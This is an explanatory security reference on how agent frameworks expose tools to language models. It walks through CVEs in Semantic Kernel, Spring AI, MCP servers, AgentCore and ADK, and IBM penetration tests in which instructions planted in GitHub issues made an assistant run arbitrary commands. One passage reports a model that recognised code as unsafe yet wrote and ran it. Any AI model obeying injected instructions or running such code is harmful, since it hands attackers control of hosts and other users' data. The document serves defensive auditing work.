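# Auditing the capabilities an agent framework actually exposes to a model

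## What does an agent framework put within a model's reach?

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it search a database, send an email or edit a file, developers connect it to an agent framework, which is software that gives the model a list of functions, called tools, and runs the ones the model requests. Well-known frameworks include LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, though a developer can write a minimal one in under a hundred lines of code.

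The tools a model can use often differ from the ones developers meant to give it. One piece of code determines which functions count as tools, another produces the descriptions the model reads, and a third picks the function to run when the model requests a tool call. Nothing forces the three to agree. Tracing a single call through the program shows where each piece is.

### One call from start to finish

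Suppose a developer is building an assistant that answers questions about the files in a project folder. She uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools that separate programs, known as servers, offer. With the protocol's Python library she writes an ordinary function and puts one extra line above it:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def read_file(path: str, max_lines: int = 200) -> str:
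    """Read a text file from the project folder."""
    return load_text(path, max_lines)
```

The line that begins with @ is a decorator, a marker that registers the function beneath it as a tool. According to the library's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the function's name becomes the name of the tool, the quoted sentence (the docstring) becomes its description, and the type hints, `str` and `int`, become its input schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. For this function the library generates the following, apart from some cosmetic labels and a schema for the output:

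```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a text file from the project folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "max_lines": {"type": "integer", "default": 200}
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The tool definition consists of a name, a description and an input schema. The model receives only this definition, while the body of the function stays in the program. The description mentions the project folder, but the schema accepts any string as a path. Whether a path outside the folder works depends on `load_text`, which neither the model nor a person reading the definition can see.

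When a user types a question, the framework sends it to the model along with the tool definitions. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation, and bills them as input. The definitions are therefore part of the prompt, and their wording can influence the model just as the rest of the prompt can.

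Suppose a user asks what the March budget file contains. The model replies with a structured request containing the name `read_file` and the argument `budget-march.txt`. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, so the framework has to find a function with that name and run it. OpenAI's sample code does this with a switch that maps `get_weather` to one function and `send_email` to another, and raises an error for any other name. The switch doesn't use the list of definitions sent to the model, so the developer or the framework has to keep the two consistent.

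Some checks happen before the function runs. The Model Context Protocol Python library rejects a word where the schema calls for an integer, or a number above a declared maximum, and returns an error that the model can use to correct its call. OpenAI has a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema. Without it, conformity is best effort, and strict mode is off by default in Chat Completions, one of the company's two main interfaces. These checks cover only the form of the arguments, so a well-formed path to the wrong file passes all of them. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call.

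After the function runs, the framework adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or outputs another function call. According to Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion*, Semantic Kernel repeats this cycle until the model returns an ordinary message or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Some tools run outside the developer's program. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and a code sandbox on its own servers, and the model may call them several times before the developer's application receives a reply. The developer enables these tools in the request but does not write the code that runs them, so an inventory of the application's functions will not include them.

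### Ways of registering a tool

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, scanned the source code of 2,214 Python MCP servers for four common patterns for defining a tool. A developer can write the description inside a decorator, use a decorator and let the library take the description from the docstring, construct a `Tool` object, or call a method such as `add_tool`. When the library relies on the docstring, a developer who doesn't write one publishes a tool with no description. Of the 19,200 tools in the sample, 2,170 had no description, and the researchers suspect that some developers do not know where the library gets its descriptions.

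Other frameworks have different rules for which functions a model can call. In Semantic Kernel, the developer adds a whole class as a plugin, but the framework exposes only the functions marked with `[KernelFunction]` in C# or `@kernel_function` in Python. Microsoft's Agent Framework needs no marker in Python. Microsoft's *Using function tools with an agent* shows that a developer can pass any function in the agent's list of tools, and that an optional decorator only adjusts the function's name, description or schema. An auditor who searches the code only for decorators will miss the undecorated functions in that list.

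With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool's code may not be in the developer's project at all. The client, the agent's side of the connection, sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, in several pages if the list is long. To run a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with a name and arguments. The specification lets the list change over time and depend on the credentials sent with the request, so that a caller gets only the tools its permissions cover, but it doesn't let the list vary from one connection to another. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in its July revision, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. For an audit, the dependence on credentials matters most, because a list fetched with an administrator's credentials may include tools that an ordinary user's agent doesn't get.

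Tool names also need checking because the lookup uses them. The specification calls only for names to be unique within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so a client that connects to both should add a prefix to tell them apart. Semantic Kernel uses the plugin name as a prefix, so `get_cart` in a pizza-ordering plugin reaches the model as `OrderPizza-get_cart`.

Frameworks also let developers hide parameters from the model. In the pizza example, the model chooses the size and toppings, while the cart number comes from an internal service and never appears in the schema. This is good practice because a model that cannot supply a cart number cannot request someone else's cart. LangChain's *tools* documents a marker for the same purpose, `InjectedToolArg`, and warns that LangChain silently drops arguments named `run_manager` or `callbacks` from the schema. An auditor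 therefore has to look at the generated definition, because the function's signature in the source code does not reliably show what the model can set.

The word "annotation" has two meanings here. A code annotation is a marker in source code, such as the decorator above, that turns a function into a tool. An MCP tool annotation is a hint that a server gives about how its tool behaves. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four such hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Deleting a code annotation can remove the tool from the model's list. Changing an MCP tool annotation doesn't affect how the tool works, though a client may stop asking the user for confirmation. A server can also attach the read-only hint to a tool that deletes files, so clients must treat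 the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

### Four names for what a model can reach

"The agent's tools" can refer to several lists that can differ, though developers tend to speak as if there were only one. The four terms below distinguish them. These terms are this reference's own shorthand and do not appear in the frameworks' documentation.

- The intended set is the tools and parameter values that the developers meant the model to have.
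- The advertised set is the tools and parameters whose definitions the framework sends to the model.
- The dispatchable set is the tools that the framework will run if a call names them, whether or not it advertised them.
- The reachable effects are everything that can happen to files, networks and data through dispatchable tools, alone or in combination.

Return to the file assistant, an invented example, and suppose that it has grown to seven tools over a few months of work.

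| Tool | Intended | Advertised | Dispatchable | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | yes | yes | yes | Registered as planned |
| `read_file` | yes | yes | yes | Registered as planned, but accepts any path |
| `save_note` | yes | yes | yes | Registered as planned; writes to a notes folder |
| `search_files` | yes | no | no | The developer forgot the decorator |
| `pick_file` | yes | yes | no | Declared without code; the application opens a file picker and supplies the answer |
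| `copy_file` | no | yes | yes | An internal helper with a decorator it should not have |
| `delete_file` | no | no | yes | The developer took it off the list sent to the model and left it in the lookup table |

The intended, advertised and dispatchable sets each contain five tools, but only three tools appear in all three sets. Comparing only the totals would miss this mismatch.

The advertised set lacks `search_files`, which the developer intended to include, and contains `copy_file`, which the developer did not. The framework also advertises `pick_file` but cannot run it, and can run `delete_file` but does not advertise it. As a result, `search_files` and `pick_file` are intended but not dispatchable, while `copy_file` and `delete_file` are dispatchable but not intended. Comparing tool names does not reveal a further difference in `read_file`. The developer meant it to take paths inside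 the project folder, but its definition allows any string, and in this example `load_text` opens whatever path it receives.

Some of these differences are more serious than others. Users will soon complain that the assistant cannot search. The gap around `pick_file` is deliberate. Microsoft documents such declaration-only tools for cases where only the user's own application can supply the answer, though an auditor should still follow the call into that application. Anyone who reads the advertised definitions can spot `copy_file`, but someone has to inspect the lookup table to find `delete_file`.

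The reachable effects are harder to count. With single calls, the model can do five things: list the project folder, read any text file that the assistant's account can open, create notes, copy any file to anywhere the account can write, and delete files. Combining calls adds at least three more. The model can move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. It can write text of its choice almost anywhere on the disk by saving a note and then copying it. If the notes folder synchronises with a company-wide shared drive, it can also publish a private file to the company by reading it and saving its contents as a note. This needs only `read_file` and `save_note`, both of which the developer intended. The total is therefore at least eight, and it would rise if another program began acting on files in the notes folder.

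A single tool can also make a very large number of effects reachable. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample tool called `code_exec` that takes free text and runs it as Python. Adding this one tool to the advertised set lets the model do whatever Python can do on that machine.

### Why the gap matters

An extra tool is a security risk because models also read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in that material. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it. In the file assistant's case, a document from an outside supplier, saved in the project folder, could contain such text. Its author has no account on the system, but if the injection works, he can use whatever the model can use, including the `copy_file` helper that the developer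 does not know she exposed.

For this reason, security researchers at Microsoft advise developers to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. They write, "The tools you expose define your attacker's affected scope." On that view, the intended set offers no protection by itself, because an attacker is limited by what the program will run.

Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, so a review of each server on its own can miss dangers that come from the combination. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because those three together allow data theft. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool for running code on the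 user's machine.

A gap in an agent framework affects the agents of everyone who uses the faulty part. Researchers report these gaps as they would flaws in any other software, and each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. CVE-2026-25592, for example, covers a file-download helper in Semantic Kernel that was accidentally marked as a tool. Many entries also have a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above is critical. Advisories normally quote the base score, which rates the flaw in general. It doesn't account for whether a particular agent loads the affected plugin or which files that agent's account can open.

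## How can one annotation or parameter expose more than the developer meant?

The download helper behind CVE-2026-25592 belonged to SessionsPythonPlugin, a part of Semantic Kernel that Microsoft had built for safety. The plugin lets an agent write Python code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own file system that Azure hosts in the cloud. The agent process runs on a separate machine, called the host, such as a company server or an employee's laptop. Code in the sandbox cannot touch the host's files, so if an attacker gets the model to write malicious code, the damage should stay inside the sandbox.

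A sandbox is of little use without data, so the plugin includes one helper function to upload files from the host to the sandbox and another to download files from the sandbox to the host. Both run on the host, with whatever permissions the agent process has.

### The marker on the download function

In May 2026 Microsoft's security researchers explained that someone had accidentally put the `[KernelFunction]` attribute on `DownloadFileAsync`, the download function in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel. That annotation alone added the function to both the advertised set and the dispatchable set, although nobody had meant the model to have it.

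The function definition the model received included a `localFilePath` parameter, which set where on the host the function saved the file. The function did not check the path, so the model could write a file anywhere the agent process could. Anyone who steered the model through prompt injection could do the same.

The model could now use one tool to create a file in the sandbox and another to copy that file to the host, even though code running inside the sandbox still could not get out. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this on a Windows machine by injecting instructions that made the agent write a script in the sandbox and save it to the host folder whose contents Windows runs when a user signs in. At the next sign-in, the script ran on the host and gave the attacker control of the machine. The developer had let the model run code only because the sandbox would contain it, and the extra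 function made that assumption false.

The upload function had the reverse flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injection could make the agent copy a password file or an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) into the sandbox, where code could read it. A stray annotation doesn't fully explain this flaw, because an agent that analyses a user's spreadsheet needs some way to get the spreadsheet into the sandbox. But the path parameter allowed every other file as well.

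Microsoft fixed the download function in .NET version 1.71.0 by removing the attribute, so the model no longer receives a definition for the function and cannot call it. According to Microsoft's researchers, this change alone breaks the attack. Microsoft also added a check for developers who call the function from their own code, since the path they pass may still come from model output. The check converts the path to its full, unambiguous form and confirms that it is in a permitted directory. Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, found that file transfer is now off by default. To enable it, a developer must set the `EnableDangerousFileUploads` option and list the permitted directories for uploads and downloads separately.

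Ponte (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Trust Gap* that the fix is incomplete, though he ran most of his tests on versions below 1.71.0. He says Microsoft closed his report as "Developer Error" because it does not consider the framework responsible for sanitising input.

### The search value that became code

The second flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected the Python version of Semantic Kernel and involved no misplaced annotation. In that version, a developer can give an agent a search tool backed by an in-memory vector store, a small database held in the program's memory that finds the records closest in meaning to a query. To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft's researchers built a hotel finder with a tool called `search_hotels`, which takes a `city`. The developer of such an agent intends the model to have this tool, and the model has to be able to choose the city, so comparing the intended tools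 with the advertised ones would find no discrepancy.

When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the tool with the value "Paris". The plugin first selects the records for that city and then ranks them by similarity to the query. To select the records, the default filter inserted the city between quotation marks in a line of Python text and passed the line to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. With an ordinary city name, the line compared each hotel's city with that name, but when the value itself contained Python, `eval()` ran part of the value as code.

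Early web applications made the same mistake when they pasted whatever a visitor typed into their SQL queries. In the hotel finder, a parameter that the schema described as a string gave much the same access as the `code_exec` sample tool in OpenAI's documentation, which runs any Python it receives. A single prompt to the agent opened the calculator on the researchers' machine, a customary, harmless way to show that an attacker could have started any program. The attack requires a way to inject instructions and an agent that uses the search plugin with the in-memory store in its default configuration.

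Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and written a validator. It parsed each filter into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the code. It rejected anything other than a lambda, a one-line function, and checked the tree against a list of dangerous names. If the filter passed, the framework ran it with Python's built-in functions removed.

Microsoft's researchers got past all of these defenses. A one-line function can still contain harmful code, and the blocklist lacked several names that their attack used. Removing the built-in functions didn't help either, because Python code can start from an ordinary value and reach the powerful parts of the language without them. Python is so flexible that a blocklist fails if its author misses even one route to a dangerous function.

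The repaired validator relies mainly on allowlists. It permits only approved function calls and certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. The only bare name a filter may use is the one for the record being examined. A blocklist remains as an extra layer, covering attributes that lead into Python's class hierarchy. Omitting something harmless from the allowlist breaks a legitimate filter and leads the developer to complain, whereas omitting something harmful from a blocklist may let an attacker take over the host.

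The fix seems to have come in stages. Release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, show that version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which probably refers to the move to an allowlist. The advisory on GitHub (2026) links version 1.39.4 to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and Miggo reached the same conclusion from reading the code. A team that stopped upgrading at 1.39.2 would have had the new filter but still been vulnerable.

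### The two flaws in the public records

Many organisations will learn of such flaws from a vulnerability database and never read a researcher's explanation. The table gives the cause of each flaw alongside the main facts from the official CVE records.

| | CVE-2026-25592 | CVE-2026-26030 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 6 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| Did the developers mean the model to have the tool? | No, in the case of the download function | Yes |
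| What the model controlled | The path of a file on the host | A search value that became part of a line of code |
| Severity score | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Category in the CVE record | Path traversal | Code injection |
| Fixed version in the CVE record | .NET 1.71.0 | Python 1.39.4 |
| Workaround | Check the path in every upload or download call | Avoid the in-memory store in production |

The categories assigned to these flaws are a poor guide to their causes. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists the download flaw under path traversal, which means tricking a program into using a file outside its permitted folder, and does not mention the annotation. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists the search flaw under code injection, but Microsoft (2026) lists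 it under "Exposed Dangerous Method or Function" in its own security guide. That label would suit the download function better. An auditor searching by category for functions that a framework exposed by accident could find the search flaw and miss the download flaw.

The entry for the download flaw first listed 1.70.0 as the fixed version, as a copy in Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) shows, but it now lists 1.71.0. Anyone who upgraded after the first announcement and did not check again may be one release behind the fix. GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) also lists Python versions below 1.39.3 as vulnerable, whereas in its May article, Microsoft tells readers to check only for .NET versions older than 1.71.0. Since that article describes the upload flaw in both languages,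 Python users have reason to follow the broader GitHub advisory. Version 1.39.4 protects them against both CVEs.

By 20 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had marked both flaws in their CVE records as having no known exploitation. Any particular agent could still have been attacked, and upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone used the flaw beforehand. For the search flaw, Microsoft advises organisations to work out how long each agent ran a vulnerable version and to check the host's logs for that period. Signs of an attack include unexpected outbound connections and programs that the agent process had no reason to start.

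### Permitted commands that can start other programs

An agent that works on software often has a terminal tool, which takes a whole command line as its parameter. Developers usually try to limit this tool to safe commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that is. In 2025, the researchers, from IBM Research, carried out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on two proprietary agent products.

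The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When a project's owner adds a special tag to a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, the assistant reads the report and its comments, examines a copy of the code and proposes a fix. Almost anyone can file an issue on a public project, so the assistant routinely reads text from strangers.

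The development team had limited its terminal tool to an allowlist of commands, compiled from those the assistant used often in benchmark tests. The team left out commands it considered dangerous, such as `rm`, which deletes files. It also banned certain options of the permitted commands and blocked output redirection.

The permitted commands included `find`, which searches for files, and `sed`, which edits text. Both can also start other programs. The team had banned the best-known `find` option for doing this, but had missed a less familiar option with a similar effect and the equivalent feature of `sed`. By planting instructions in an issue, the testers could therefore run any command on the platform that hosted the assistant. They opened a connection from there to their own server and found that they could reach cloud storage holding copies of the repositories that other users had connected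 to the service, so an issue on one project could expose the code of another.

`sed` was also a problem when it only edited text. If the error messages in an issue didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. The testers invented error messages and told the assistant to alter its own copy of the code until it matched them. The original project was unharmed, but the assistant then based its proposed repair on code that an attacker had shaped. A filter that checks command names and options cannot catch this, because every command involved is a legitimate edit.

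After the tests, the IBM researchers asked the development teams what security measures they had put in place beforehand. The GitHub assistant's team cited user approval, arguing that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The tests undercut that argument because the owner could approve an issue without seeing the instructions in it. GitHub's formatting lets an author write text that is invisible on the finished page, but the assistant reads the raw version.

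The team had also relied on its lists of permitted and forbidden commands. Besides the overlooked features of `find` and `sed`, the testers found that the tool skipped the check for forbidden commands once a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

Finally, the developers assumed the company's cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications and was monitored. But the monitoring looked for outside threats, and the assistant was a trusted internal service, so its malicious actions raised no alarm.

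The second product was a platform on which customers build their own chatbots. Its tools included a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, both intended to run arbitrary code. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they thought of the platform as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into service. The commands did no more than their names suggested, but the code could reach more than expected. It ran in a container, a partly isolated environment on a shared machine, which had unrestricted outbound network access and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. The container's storage also persisted between runs, so one customer might be able to read what another had left behind.

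The model was little help as a safeguard. When the testers asked for code that would give an outside server control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging screen where customers could run custom tools directly with any arguments, so a refusal from the model would not have protected the host.

Two tests cannot show how common these weaknesses are. Eykholt and colleagues do not name the products. They had the source code for the GitHub assistant, which sped up the work, although they believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experiment. The tests do show that a company's internal reviews can miss weaknesses already known from open-source agents. A broader survey of open-source coding and computer-use agents, Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, found command filters that attackers could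 bypass in 10 of 11 tools, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### What it takes to treat every parameter as hostile

Because of the two Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft advises treating every parameter a model can influence as attacker-controlled. The cases above support this advice but also show that it is not enough.

In two of these cases, the developers knew which parameter was dangerous but chose an inadequate defence. Semantic Kernel's team wrote a validator for search filters, and the GitHub assistant's team wrote a filter for commands.

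In the download function, by contrast, nobody had checked the path at all. Its developers would presumably have restricted `localFilePath` if they had regarded it as hostile, but they had not meant the model to have the function, so they had no reason to think a model could set the parameter. Microsoft's advice works only for developers who know which parameters the model can set. Even the generated definitions may not list them all, since some frameworks will run tools they never advertised.

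In the attack that used invented error messages, the harm came through the assistant's copy of the code, which later steps treated as fact. Even perfect validation of every parameter would not have protected a developer who trusted the files that earlier calls had changed.

It is safer to validate parameters strictly from the beginning, even for an agent that reads only what its owner types and runs on the owner's own machine. An outsider has no way to inject instructions into such an agent, and the owner could run any command without its help, so strict validation protects the owner only from the model's mistakes. But such an agent rarely stays so simple. Once someone adds a web search or connects a mailbox, strangers can influence every parameter of every tool it already has, and the developer who wrote those tools may have left long ago.

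How much that costs depends on the parameter. For a file path it costs very little. In the earlier example of the file assistant, a few lines in `load_text` would confine the model to the project folder:

```python
ROOT = Path("/srv/project").resolve()

def load_text(path: str, max_lines: int) -> str:
    target = (ROOT / path).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("That file is outside the project folder")
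    return "\n".join(target.read_text().splitlines()[:max_lines])
```

The function works out which file the path refers to, following any links, before it checks whether that file is in the folder. If it checked only the text of the path, it could approve a path that leads outside the folder. The developer still has to decide what belongs in the folder, because the model can read everything there, including a password file left by a colleague.

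A search value is nearly as easy to handle if the developer never turns it into code. The program can compare the city with each record directly, so it doesn't matter what the value contains. Semantic Kernel instead kept filters that run as code and restricted what they may contain. This preserves some flexibility, but the framework's developers have to maintain a validator.

Command lines take far more work to restrict. What a command can do depends on the program it starts, and few developers know every feature of every program on their allowlist. The GitHub assistant's team could have removed `find` and `sed`, but had included them because the assistant used them in its work. Developers could also replace the terminal with narrower tools, such as one that searches for a phrase and another that replaces a line, but they would have to write each tool and give up whatever the tools do not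 cover. Eykholt and colleagues recommend assuming that any code an agent runs is hostile and limiting the damage it can do. They advise running it under an account with few permissions, allowing network connections only to approved addresses, and granting access according to the user, the repository and the task.

Microsoft tells Semantic Kernel users that they only need to upgrade, not rewrite their agents. That should be true for most of them, but developers whose agents transfer files now also have to turn the feature on and decide which directories to permit. A developer who could not upgrade could write a function filter to check the path in every upload and download call. Microsoft's *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024) describes these filters as a way to control how and when an application's functions run. The search flaw had no comparable stopgap, and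 its official workaround was to stop using the in-memory store in production.

Neither Microsoft nor Eykholt and colleagues put a figure on these costs, in working hours or in tasks an agent can no longer complete. The IBM researchers do describe what happens as restrictions accumulate, based on the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. OpenClaw relies heavily on allowlists, which users can set for the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool, with complicated rules about which setting takes precedence. The researchers warn that users may misunderstand the rules or loosen them for convenience. An audit may then find nothing wrong, because the policy is valid as written even though it isn't what the user intended.

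Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents have outgrown the security knowledge of typical developers and users, and that researchers should supply hardened sandboxes that anyone can add with a simple call. These would save developers a lot of work, but developers would still have to check which of a sandbox's functions the model receives. The SessionsPythonPlugin was roughly this kind of ready-made sandbox, and its download helper gave the model a way around it.

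## Can a call reach a tool that was not offered to the model?

A call can reach a tool that was not offered to the model if the framework looks up the requested name somewhere other than the list it sent to the model. This is why the file assistant can still run `delete_file`.

A model can output a call to a tool whose definition it never received, because a tool call is only text in a set format. Injected instructions can supply the tool's name and arguments. The attacker has to know or guess the name, which isn't hard if the application's code is public or the name is as obvious as `delete_file`.

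### Spring AI searched the whole application

Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, lets developers choose a different list of tools for each request. For example, a shop could register one tool for checking orders and another for issuing refunds in the same application, but send the refund tool's definition only with requests from staff. In August 2026, Spring announced in *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026) that the library did not fully enforce such lists when it ran tool calls (CVE-2026-59318).

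HeroDevs, which sells support for old software versions, explains the cause in *CVE-2026-59318*. Spring AI first looked for the requested tool's name in the request's tool list. If the name wasn't there, it searched a registry of every tool in the application and ran any match with the arguments the model had supplied. In the shop, a customer who got the model to name the refund tool could have issued a refund.

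The flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.9, 1.1.0 to 1.1.8, and 2.0.0. Anyone can download the fixed version 2.0.1, but Spring offers the fixes for the older lines, 1.0.10 and 1.1.9, only to customers with enterprise support. A team on version 1.1 without a support contract therefore has to move to a new major version to get the fix.

Spring rates the flaw as medium. *CVE-2026-59318* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer security team, gives a score of 6.5, while Enginsight's *CVE-2026-59318* lists 9.8 from the US standards agency NIST. The lower score is for a difficult attack by someone who already has an account and needs another person to act. The higher one is for an easy attack by anyone on the network, with complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Neither score can fit every application, because the damage depends on which other tools the developer registered.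 An attack through a public chatbot can do much more damage if the application also has a refund tool than if its other tools only look up opening hours.

### MCP servers that hid tools without disabling them

An MCP server handles requests to list its tools separately from requests to call one, so it can have the same flaw. For example, mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organisation's applications. Its operator can limit agents to read-only tools, non-destructive tools or a list of named tools. Before version 3.6.0, the server applied these limits only when it listed its tools, not when it ran a call. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic" and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

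Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security discovered the flaw. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, republishes the full advisory as *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026). According to the advisory, tests on a running cluster covered all three kinds of limit, and each time the server left its deletion tool off the list but still ran it when a client called it. An auditor who requested the list would have concluded that the read-only setting worked.

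Requiring clients to log in did not solve the problem, because the login controlled who could connect but not which tools they could use. In development and test environments, the server often runs with full administrative rights over the cluster, so any client that could reach it could take over the whole cluster. The repaired server applies the same filter to tool calls as to the tool list, and returns an error for any tool outside the permitted set.

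A flaw in mcp-memory-service, which stores information for agents to recall later, had a similar effect (CVE-2026-49291). The service's ordinary web interface required write permission to add or delete a memory, but its MCP interface required only read permission for every tool. A read-only client could therefore delete an agent's memories or plant false ones for it to use later. Vulners' *CVE-2026-49291* gives 10.65.3 as the patched version. The advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *mcp-memory-service*, recommends checking the permission for each tool when it is called and testing that the server refuses forbidden calls before they reach the stored data.

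Another advisory that Corgea reproduces describes the same gap for whole servers. The Obot gateway, which connects users to many MCP servers, left restricted servers out of a user's menu but still let the user connect to them directly.

Reading the tool policy of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, would not have revealed two flaws in how it was enforced. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), OpenClaw filtered its core tools according to the owner's policy and only then added the tools from bundled MCP servers, so a tool that the policy denied could stay available. This flaw has a score of 5.2 and is fixed in version 2026.4.20. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a separate flaw, in which one way of starting a session could miss the list of forbidden tools meant for it.

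### Calls that no model made

In the Spring AI case, the model did request the tool, even if an attacker had steered it. Some frameworks have also run tools without any request from a model. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented research on this problem, which they call CoreBreak, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, according to Straiker's guide to the talks. *CoreBreak*, on the security blog trackr.live, connects the research to four CVEs in products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. All three companies had released fixes before the talk, and trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

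Many of a developer's safeguards don't affect a call that never passes through the model. These include instructions that forbid certain actions, filters on the model's input and output, and tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests. The attacker also doesn't have to persuade the model to make the call, and can set every argument exactly.

The Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is a hosted AWS service that runs the cycle of model replies and tool calls for its customers. An application sends it a conversation whose messages can contain text and structured blocks, including tool-call blocks, which should come from the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if a caller wrote a tool-call block into the last message of a request, the harness could run the named tool directly. The caller had to be logged in. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.1.

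According to AWS, the impact "was limited to the tools configured on a given harness." A caller could run only the tools the customer had configured, and nothing if there were none. Unlike the Spring AI flaw, CVE-2026-18830 therefore did not make the dispatchable set differ from the advertised set. The risk still depends on the tools, since a caller gains almost nothing by skipping the model if the only tool looks up the weather, but can choose the command if the harness has a tool for running shell commands.

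The harness now rejects tool-call blocks in the final message. AWS made this change on its own servers by 31 July, so customers had nothing to install. In *Security and access controls*, AWS warns that anyone who passes the login check can still reach the configured tools through the model. It leaves customers to decide whom to let in and to check what those callers send.

The fix doesn't cover customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, the more general service beneath the harness. Many of them may use Strands Agents, the open-source library that the harness relies on. The library's Python version also runs a tool call in the latest message without consulting the model, and Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* documents this as intended behaviour. trackr.live defends it as a legitimate way to resume interrupted work, as long as only the application can write to the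 message history. The behaviour becomes dangerous when a developer passes structured input from a caller straight to the agent. When trackr.live examined the library in August, it had no CVE for this and no patched version, so a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions would not have flagged the problem.

A developer can accept only plain text from callers, or remove tool-call blocks from the end of the history until the last message has none. Strands Agents recommends building the history entirely from trusted sources, because removing those blocks can still leave forged tool results in the history. A forged result doesn't start a tool by itself, but it can mislead the model about what an earlier call returned and so influence its next request.

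Vercel's flaws affected two packages that connect an agent to the coding programs Codex and OpenCode, which run in a sandbox. The developer can also offer tools that run on the host, for example to fetch a password or deploy a website. A relay passes calls from the sandbox to these tools. According to *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the relay accepted a call from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Other code in the sandbox, including a malicious package that the project had installed, could pass that test and then call any tool the host offered.

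The attack works only on Linux, during an active session with at least one host tool, and with untrusted code already in the sandbox. Both flaws have a score of 6.3. Version 1.0.29 of the Codex package fixes CVE-2026-64650, and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package fixes CVE-2026-64651. Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) has Codex in its title but the OpenCode package in its description, so a reader who relies on the description could check the wrong package.

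### An approval for a different call

Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK) had a flaw that allowed both kinds of failure. In September 2025 Google added a confirmation step, which lets a developer require someone to approve a call before ADK runs it (release notes, *github google/adk-python v1.14.0*, 2025). The approval comes back as an event in the session history, and ADK then continues with the call.

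OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists three things that ADK failed to check when it received an approval:

- whether the tool was registered to the agent that was about to run it
- whether the tool needed confirmation at all
- whether the arguments matched those in the original call.

Without the check on registration, a forged approval could reach a tool outside the agent's set. Without the check on arguments, an attacker could change the amount or recipient in a genuine request to pay a supplier £50. An attacker could also forge an approval for a call the model never made. trackr.live describes another route in ADK's resumable mode, which accepted tool calls inside events from the user. Version 2.5.0 fixes both problems.

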